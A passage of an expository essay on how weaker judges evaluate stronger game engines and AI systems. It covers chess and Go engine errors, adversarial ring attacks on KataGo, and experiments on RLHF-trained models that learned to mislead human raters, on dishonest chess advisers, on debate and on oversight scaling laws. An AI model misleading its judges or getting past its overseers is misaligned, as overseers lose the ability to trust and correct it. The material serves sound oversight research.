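Of about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, 64% were within a pawn of equality. For experts, the difficult lines were concentrated in these positions, while for beginners they were common even when one side was several pawns ahead. However, all the games were by leading players, so beginners were modeled only by a value of Δ₀. The measure also counts a choice between two equally good moves as very difficult, although the player loses nothing by choosing either. It shows how hard it is to reproduce the engine's line rather than how likely a player is to lose.

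Regan and colleagues measured the mistakes people made and found that the average error per move was smallest near equality and grew as either side's advantage increased, much more steeply for people than for engines. This is compatible with Barthelemy's result because, near equality, the best move may be hard to identify while several others are almost as good.

Errors may grow because people perceive a loss of half a pawn as smaller when they are already four pawns ahead, much as shoppers care less about a small saving on an expensive item. Or people may be taking sensible risks, since half a pawn affects the result less in a lopsided game. Regan and colleagues reasoned that if risk-taking were the cause, the point of smallest error should move by about a pawn when the opponent is 150 points stronger or weaker, because the result is most in doubt there. It stayed at 0.00, which counts against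 risk-taking as the whole explanation.

In the same data, players who were ahead against a higher-rated opponent made notably larger errors than others with the same advantage. A lead is therefore worth less to the weaker player than a curve fitted to games between equals would suggest.

Having the move is a slight disadvantage for human players. At almost any evaluation, they scored 2–3% less when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's, so the player to move in an even position scored a little under 49%. Regan and colleagues attribute this to the player to move having the first opportunity to blunder, and players made large mistakes on about 4% of moves. The difference disappeared in games between engines, which rarely blunder so badly.

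### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, are the most extreme test. Nobody disputes which side is ahead. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run odds-playing bots based on Leela, estimates a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. If two copies of Stockfish played on from a position at +3.00, the side ahead would win over 99.9% of the time.

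The table lists the main results from 2024 to 2026. Times are minutes per player plus seconds added per move.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 3+2 | 1 win, 1 draw, 4 losses |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Other games, initially 5+3 | 1 win, 1 draw, 2 losses |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
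| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 | 6 wins, 4 draws |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Other games, initially 10+5 | 3 draws, 1 loss |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| 2025 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | Rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
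| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for a knight | 3+1 | Lost 14–20 |

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the Navara and Liang scores, and *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Lenderman's. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's matches. Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, had expected the extra rook to matter more than it did.

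In the last match in the table, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the match as part of an open challenge, with a $300 prize for the first titled player to win more games than they lost. At the faster time limits used at first, Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players. Xiong lost on the first day but eventually won the prize at the slower limit. Nobody else managed an even score.

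### Training for a weaker opponent

An ordinary engine plays odds games badly for the same reason that win-rate engines play handicap Go badly. Its estimates are almost equally low for every move, so it may make a series of exchanges that leaves its opponent with a simple win.

The first remedy was contempt, a setting that adjusts the engine's forecast of results for a weaker opponent. For the Navara match, the developers used a normal network with contempt set for a much weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, gives the setting as 450 rating points. With contempt, the engine again rates some moves above others. But contempt doesn't change the network's initial move preferences, which still come from games between equals.

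Later in 2024, the developers retrained the network on knight-odds games between the earlier version and an engine that imitates strong human play. From the results, the new network could learn which positions a humanlike opponent tends to win with an extra knight and which ones it tends to mishandle. This new version faced Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. At three minutes plus two seconds per move, the earlier version had scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara, and the new one scored 8 out of 10 against Liang. By the Elo formula, this is an improvement of about 430 points. The figure is very uncertain because there were so few games and the opponents were different, but the developers report similar results for the new version against other top grandmasters.

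The odds bots avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 in material than by 5 to 4. The bots also keep positions complicated, which fits an earlier finding by Anderson and colleagues that the difficulty of a position predicts blunders much better than the player's rating or remaining time. Sadler, an English grandmaster, writes that in odds games creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to accept a still worse position to get winning chances.

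On the forum where Kaufman reported the Nakamura result, one contributor argued that this works because people fall for tricks, and that it would probably fail against engines. Kaufman disagreed. In his team's tests, giving odds to a 2500-rated person was about as hard as giving them to an equally strong bot that had learned from human games. Such bots may share human weaknesses, so the tests don't show whether this works against other engines. Kaufman expects an advantage against those too, but a smaller one.

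### How much extra time helps

More time helps the side that is ahead in material. Liang scored 2 out of 10 in the fastest games of the match but 2.5 out of 4 in the slower ones. Even the early knight-odds bot won 178 games and drew 2 at one minute per player plus one second per move, against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. In games of five minutes or longer, it was only about as strong as a human grandmaster.

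The slow rook-odds games took place in Jerusalem, under supervision and with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, at that speed, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. People who build the bots made these estimates. Also, 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, an age at which ratings often lag behind ability. If the players were underrated, Leela did better than its result suggests.

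No one in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure. Lichess warns that accuracy tends to be high in lopsided positions, where most moves barely change the winning chances, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The losing scores are more telling, because some players lost with 90–92%. They played mostly good moves, but a few errors were enough to lose a game they had started with an extra rook.

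### Which way the forecast errs

If a forecast assumes that the engine plays both sides, replacing one side with a weaker player should, on average, improve the other side's result. For perfect play this is a theorem. A player who follows a perfect strategy gets at least the minimax value against any opponent, and may get more if the opponent makes mistakes. Real engines sometimes misjudge a position, as AlphaGo did in the game it lost to Lee, so the rule can fail in a single game. But when the estimate is sound, it understates the stronger side's chances against a weaker opponent.

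The odds bots make a milder version of this assumption, and even that can lose them points. They treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so they often allow a draw by repetition when the human opens well. In Jerusalem the weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and frequently lost. Leela's performance rating was therefore 2417 against the players rated 2150 or above, but only 2321 over all its rook-odds games. It could probably have won the games it drew this way against the weaker players.

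In Go, KataGo's estimated win rate was only 1% at the start of Shin Jin-seo's third two-stone game. Shin won that game, but he had lost the first and had never won in practice at that handicap before the match.

The same correction applies to AlphaGo's estimates in Seoul. At move 90 of game 5, AlphaGo put its win rate at 84%, which is equivalent to an advantage of about 290 rating points. If AlphaGo was also 200 points stronger than Lee, a figure chosen only for illustration, adding the two raises its expected score to about 94%. That is somewhat too high, because part of the game was already over and Lee had fewer moves left in which to make mistakes. But the commentators who called the position open still misjudged Lee's chances by more than AlphaGo's 84% implies.

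## When a move that looks like a mistake is one

When an observer thinks a much stronger player has just made a mistake, it is usually the observer who has misjudged the position. Yudkowsky (2016), who works on the risks of advanced AI, turned this into a rule in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, written during the match in Seoul. He says that if you think X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo played an inferior move.

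The rule doesn't assume that AlphaGo plays perfectly. Yudkowsky compares its moves to the prices of heavily traded shares, which sometimes move a long way, but in a direction that an ordinary investor can't predict. AlphaGo presumably makes mistakes, but on this view a human professional can't identify them.

Yudkowsky calls this property instrumental efficiency. It depends on the observer as well as the engine, since a stronger engine could find mistakes in AlphaGo's games that no professional would. Anyone who can predict a systematic difference between an engine's moves and the winning ones has found an inefficiency, and the rule no longer holds for those moves.

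### How much an observer's objection should count

Suppose an observer flags 80% of a player's real errors as mistakes, and also flags 10% of the good moves. If *e* is the proportion of moves that are errors, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged move really is an error:

0.8*e* / (0.8*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*))

A very strong player might err on 2% of moves. Out of 1,000 moves, 20 are errors, and the observer flags 16 of them. The other 980 are good, and the observer flags 98 of those. Only 16 of the 114 flagged moves, or 14%, are errors.

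A weaker player might err on 200 of 1,000 moves. The observer then flags 160 of the 200 errors and 80 of the 800 good moves, so 67% of the flagged moves are errors. The observer is equally perceptive with both players, but should usually distrust an objection to the stronger player's move and believe one to the weaker player's. Half of the flagged moves are errors when the player errs on one move in nine.

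Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than this. In the first case, a flag still raises the chance of an error from 2% to 14%, because the observer flags errors eight times as often as good moves. If professionals can't recognise AlphaGo's errors, they flag good and bad moves equally often, and a flag doesn't change the chance of an error. So the rule depends more on whether the observer can recognise an error than on how rarely the engine errs.

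An observer who counts points, for example, will object to many slack moves by an engine that is ahead. If the observer therefore flags 30% of good moves instead of 10%, only 5% of the very strong player's flagged moves are errors.

A second opinion helps. If two such observers judged independently, a move they both flagged would be an error 57% of the time, even at the 2% error rate. But experts who have studied the same books and games tend to dislike the same good moves, so the real figure would be lower.

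All this assumes that errors are spread evenly over the game. Suppose instead that the engine still errs on 2% of moves overall, but makes most of those errors in one unusual kind of position.

| Kind of position | Share of positions | Engine's error rate | Chance that a flagged move is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5% | 30% | 77% |
| All others | 95% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Both together | 100% | 2% | 14% |

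An observer who always defers to this engine will judge 86% of the flagged moves correctly, but only 23% of those in the unusual positions. Observers who know about these positions can object to the flagged moves there and defer everywhere else. Without that knowledge, they can only use the 86% average, which is too high for the unusual positions and too low for the rest.

### Move 37

The rule's best-known success is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Lee had just claimed territory on the right with a stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the side towards the centre. Redmond first thought this was a transmission error and said that a more normal move would have supported AlphaGo's stones in the lower right.

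*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says the move looked like a beginner's. It seemed to let Lee make the whole right side solid, and more than half of the points on a Go board lie within three lines of an edge. Lee left his chair and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he replied.

Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This estimate measures how rarely people play such a move, not how good it is. The low probability weighed heavily against the move in AlphaGo's search, but AlphaGo chose it after looking ahead.

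Lee never made the right side solid. He felt he had to defend above it instead, and near the end of the game AlphaGo pushed his border back two lines from where it could have been. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, since a player can win despite a mistake. KataGo's later choice of the same move, after one preparatory exchange, is better evidence.

The experts' doubts came from their experience of human games, where they had almost never seen such a move and so had little chance to learn whether it worked. A strong feeling that a move is wrong may only reflect how rare it is. An expert's objection to an unfamiliar move therefore deserves less weight than their objection to an ordinary one.

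### Game 4

The rule failed three days later, when Lee had already lost the match and was playing White. He took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework, planning to invade it late. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Redmond said that Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 without success.

Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, describes how Lee thought for 16 minutes before invading AlphaGo's area. After a few quick moves, he clearly needed forcing moves to make the attack work, but the commentators couldn't see any. He thought for another six minutes and then played move 78, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's.

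Redmond hadn't anticipated the move, but saw at once that it would give Lee his forcing moves unless AlphaGo found an answer. AlphaGo's policy network had given the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37.

AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. According to tweets by Hassabis in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the win rate estimated by its value network was around 70% at that point and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore overestimated its chances for about eight moves. Hassabis gave no figures for the moves in between, so the estimate may have slipped a little before it collapsed.

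For those eight moves, an observer who shared Redmond's concern would have understood the game better than one who relied on AlphaGo's estimate. But the commentators who called move 78 brilliant probably misjudged it too. After reviewing the game, Redmond was convinced that the move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo's 70% may have been reasonable until it played the wrong reply. Lee's move won because AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly, although a perfect player would have.

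The next morning DeepMind's team was still trying to understand what had happened. The low probability of move 78 explains why AlphaGo's search would have explored it little in advance. It doesn't explain AlphaGo's reply at move 79, because by then every line of the search began with Lee's stone already on the board. The search must also have missed or undervalued something that came later. Taylor notes that AlphaGo had not encountered a position like this in the amateur games it learned from or in its games against itself.

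At the press conference, which The Korea Times (2017) transcribed, DeepMind's side said that AlphaGo "may have holes in its knowledge". One of DeepMind's main reasons for coming to Seoul had been to find a player strong enough to expose them.

AlphaGo then made more real mistakes, including moves 87 and 161, which Kierulf (2016) identifies in *Wishful Thinking* as threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later options. Kierulf connects the decline to AlphaGo's goal of maximising its chance of winning, which worked well only while that chance was good. An engine's error rate can therefore change within a game, and an observer who had rightly deferred to AlphaGo for the first 78 moves should have stopped deferring after that.

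Yudkowsky had posted the rule while AlphaGo was winning game 3, and added a correction after it lost game 4. He conceded that the loss "at least partially invalidated" the post and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He also wondered whether the close games were just a quirk of AlphaGo's search method rather than a sign of extreme skill.

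The correction doesn't help an observer recognise the stupid moves. When AlphaGo lost a group in game 5, Redmond thought it looked like the same sort of mistake as in game 4, according to Google, but this time AlphaGo's win rate barely moved.

### Deep Blue in 1997

The "Kasparov Window" is Yudkowsky's name for the range in which an engine is superhuman in some ways but flawed enough that a person can learn its weaknesses and sometimes win. Garry Kasparov was the world chess champion when he lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. He may have lost partly because he gave the machine too much credit.

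Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, Deep Blue was already losing and was considering a move that would have delayed defeat as long as possible. At the last second it switched to a rook move that lost immediately. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, says in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that a bug made it play a random move.

Kasparov's team spent that night looking for the logic behind the move. They supposedly concluded that Deep Blue had rejected the more natural move because it had found a forced checkmate 20 or more moves away, according to an account by Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of Deep Blue's developers, that Klein (2022) repeats in *Neural Networks for Chess*. The move had no merit, but the team looked for some, as Yudkowsky's rule recommends.

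Klein suggests that people who knew how hard it is to program such a machine would have considered a bug much more likely. An engine's error rate has to include such bugs, even though they have nothing to do with how well it evaluates positions.

In the second game, Kasparov at first made the opposite error. He expected Deep Blue to take material whenever it could, but it chose a quiet bishop move that kept his pieces shut in. He couldn't believe a computer had found the move, and he hinted that people had helped.

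Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) give a simpler explanation in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had started with a greedier move, found that it gave Kasparov too much activity, and switched after about 15 minutes, five times its usual thinking time. Its search was deep enough to find all of this. Klein points out that other engines released in 1997 could also find the move, and that Kasparov has since written that he was wrong and owes the team an apology.

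By the end of that game, Kasparov was overestimating Deep Blue. He resigned, and chess players on the internet soon worked out that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't escape. Deep Blue had allowed this because the draw lay slightly beyond its search depth.

Campbell thinks Kasparov overlooked the draw because he assumed Deep Blue would never make such a mistake. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard says Kasparov rejects the idea that the bug in game 1 affected him. But Greengard agrees that the computer got "the benefit of the doubt" in game 2, and that Kasparov would have thought the draw worth a try against a human.

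Neither Campbell nor Greengard can know exactly why Kasparov missed the draw, which, as Schaeffer and Plaat say, was hard to find. Still, he didn't need to settle whether Deep Blue had erred before playing on. If it hadn't, he would have lost only a little time and some pride, so even a small chance of a mistake was worth testing. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

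### Fortresses

In his correction, Yudkowsky kept the rule for chess, because by 2016 chess engines had been far beyond the Kasparov Window for years. But even a very strong chess engine can misjudge a fortress, a position in which one side has more material but can't make progress.

In *Why You Should Not Trust Chess Engines Blindly*, Pasini and Grigoryan describe a position that can arise from a composed puzzle. White has an extra bishop and can win two more pawns. Black's king steps back and forth in the corner, guarding the pawn beside it. White's bishop can only reach dark squares, so it can't attack that pawn, and any attempt to drive the king out ends in stalemate. The position is therefore a draw, but the engine evaluated it at about +5 for White, which would mean an expected score of 86% on the Lichess curve.

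An engine's search always finds another harmless move for White, and White still has the extra material at the end of each line. The draw becomes official only when the position repeats three times or 50 moves pass without a capture or pawn move, and White can delay that beyond the depth of the search. A person can see without searching that nothing can change.

This could also have led the engine to play the wrong move. White can win from the puzzle's starting position, but only with one particular bishop move. The engine scored all of White's moves at about +5, and its top-ranked move leads to the fortress, so an observer who objected to that move would have been right.

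Blocked positions caused similar trouble in real games. Klein describes a 2008 online game in which the engine Rybka had more material than Hikaru Nakamura in a position that neither side could easily open. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because its evaluation put it ahead. It eventually made a bad move to keep avoiding the draw, and lost.

These examples date from 2008 and 2019, and today's stronger engines may handle some of them. But they show that a human objection to an engine's move deserves trust when it comes with an argument anyone can check, as it does when a player recognises a fortress. An observer who objects only with such an argument will miss most errors but will rarely object to a good move. Suppose the engine errs on 2% of its moves, and this observer flags 10% of the errors and 0.1% of the good moves. Then 67% of the flagged moves are errors, compared with 14% for the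 observer who relies on judgement.

### Attacks on KataGo

In 2016 Yudkowsky expected clearly superhuman Go engines without bugs to exist within a few years. KataGo is clearly superhuman, but it has a weakness that a person can learn to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training another engine, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could check what KataGo's network would output in any position, but had no access to the network's internal parameters.

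The adversary learned to build a small group that KataGo would surround with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

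In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its win rate at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo had many chances to save the ring and took none. Anyone who knew the trick could have recognized the moves that passed up those chances as mistakes while KataGo rated its win as nearly certain.

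Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. The attack worked even when Pelrine gave KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Checking KataGo's evaluation with another engine might not have exposed the error. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. People have also used ring attacks to beat FineArt and SAI. So when engines that learned in similar ways agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that the evaluation is right than it seems.

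KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a newer KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. For the second, the researchers trained a KataGo network and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go engine built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual type. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each one.

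| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks in the table are all variations on the ring.

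The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. But Tseng and colleagues found that none of the three defences withstood a new attack. Training protected an engine from attacks it had already faced, but a slightly different ring still beat it. To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

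KataGo's excellent average record is still accurate, but it comes from ordinary games. In the example with clustered errors, unusual positions made up only 5% of the total. An opponent who knows about them can steer every game towards one, and the engine's average error rate is then a poor guide to how it will play.

An outside observer may not know that such positions exist. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did, three years later. Anyone who always deferred to KataGo during that time would have been right almost every time but learned nothing about rings. If a blind spot appears in one ordinary game out of 10,000, someone who studies 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

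An engine may deserve more trust when it departs from custom by itself than when an opponent has led it into an unfamiliar position. AlphaGo chose move 37 itself, after its search had examined the consequences. In game 4 and the ring attacks, the opponent created the unusual position, and the engine's estimate stayed high when it should have fallen. This distinction is only a weak guide, though, since Deep Blue also chose its strange rook move itself, because of a bug.

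## What happens when weaker judges assess stronger AI systems

Unlike a Go engine, a language model usually gives an argument for its answer, so whoever checks the answer has to judge the argument too. Several experiments have measured how well weaker judges do this, first in chess and then with language models.

### Honest and dishonest chess advisers

*Deception Chess*, a post by the user Zane on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a weak player had three stronger advisers, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. Zane meant it as a small model of people relying on AI advice they can't fully check. By a very rough estimate, the player, Alex, had a rating of 800–900 and the advisers 1500–1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane put at 1200–1300.

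Alex won, but afterwards he gave a 70% chance to the wrong adviser being honest. He had focused on judging the moves, avoided anything that looked risky, and trusted advice that all three advisers agreed on. This worked partly by luck. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, made up a warning that the queen might be trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the danger was real and the quieter move was best. At move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice leading to a simple ending that Zane thought was won, but Alex found it suspicious and declined.

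Aphyer had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray Alex late, but the opponent collapsed first.

In the second game, a beginner called Max had advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Short of time, he took a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion and lost his queen, although the honest adviser had insisted the capture was a terrible blunder. Yet Max was better than Alex at spotting liars. He was sure the adviser who suggested the capture was lying, and when he learned there were two liars, he named the other with 90% confidence.

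Zane organised only these two games, far too few to say how often such a player would win, but they show that spotting a liar and choosing a good move are separate skills. The second game also suggests why a larger gap makes honesty harder to recognise. The advisers could explain little to Max beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, which the dishonest ones could do just as convincingly.

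### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Judges may be able to learn what a stronger system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

The researchers compared the activity inside AlphaZero's network along the line it chose with the activity along worse lines from the same search. A consistent difference might correspond to an idea behind the choice. They kept an idea only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find such moves and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Under 2% of the candidate ideas passed both tests.

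Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions (13 of 52) and 47% afterwards (24 of 51). All four improved, but by different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work when it would otherwise have lost.

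The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Solutions counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable given the engine's strength but means the test measured agreement with the teacher. The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero in a way that Alex and Max couldn't trust their advisers. Even with that trust, and with ideas selected for being teachable, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

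### Wrong answers that people approve of

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the training rewards those too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. The other model wrote programs, which ten students could test for up to ten minutes. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

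| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests per problem | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but judges approved of their answers more often. In the first row, the judges did worse than they would have by guessing. Judges spent at least as long on the answers as before. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently, while the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a student was likely to try.

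In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the experiment's code. During training, the reading model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. The model that scored its answers saw none of the story. As a result, the scoring model could only reward answers for sounding right, and the reading model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

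When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with general chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human judging, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. Their result casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not on the finding that people accepted these wrong answers, whatever produced them.

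### Judges who question or consult an AI

Three minutes is very little time to read a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people about seven minutes per question and let them query the model. The questions were on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions, each with two possible answers. They knew that the model, an early version of the one behind ChatGPT, was right most of the time. Its first answer was right on three of the four questions.

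Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time. The figures imply that they were correct about 82% of the time when the model's first answer was correct, but only 37.5% of the time (72 of 192 cases) when it was wrong.

The judges weren't simply deferring to the model, though. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds they gave to its first answer by 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. They overcame a wrong answer in 72 cases. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer.

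Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not reliably better than the other half's 69%. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. The people working with the model probably did well partly because they had knowledge it lacked. They could answer what they knew and leave the rest to the model, but this strategy stops working once the model has all the knowledge they have.

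Developers can also give the judge a second AI that points out flaws or does part of the checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls this rater assistance and warns that people find it hard to add anything when the AI is already the better judge. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

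In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Seeing an AI's verdict can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. In an invented example, an AI judges 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. People working alone get 650 of those 800 right and 100 of the other 200, for an overall accuracy of 75%. When they see the AI's verdict first, they get 780 of the 800 right but only 40 of the 200. Their accuracy rises to 82%, while the number of AI errors they catch falls from 100 to 40.

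### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods as part of a study of 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

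Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But the judges in the debate group started below chance, so they would have reached 50% if they had dropped their initial beliefs and guessed. With only about 90 judges in that group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but these judges still chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time.

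Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements of small groups, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Individual judges were also more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when at least 75% confident.

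An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 also favoured debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others changed little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but its judges have a narrower task. They see a problem and a proposed answer, then read a critic's argument about that answer.

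AI judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of one model, instructed them to hold opposing beliefs, and let them discuss a debate. Judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Likewise, some Go engines that learned in similar ways fell for the same ring attack.

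### A curve for the gap between judge and system

None of these experiments shows how a judge's chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. It treats oversight as a game between a judge, called the Guard, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In each game, an AI model has one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of success.

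These ratings depend on a model's general ability, *g*, along a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- below *g*₁, the rating stays at its minimum, because the model can't play the game at all;
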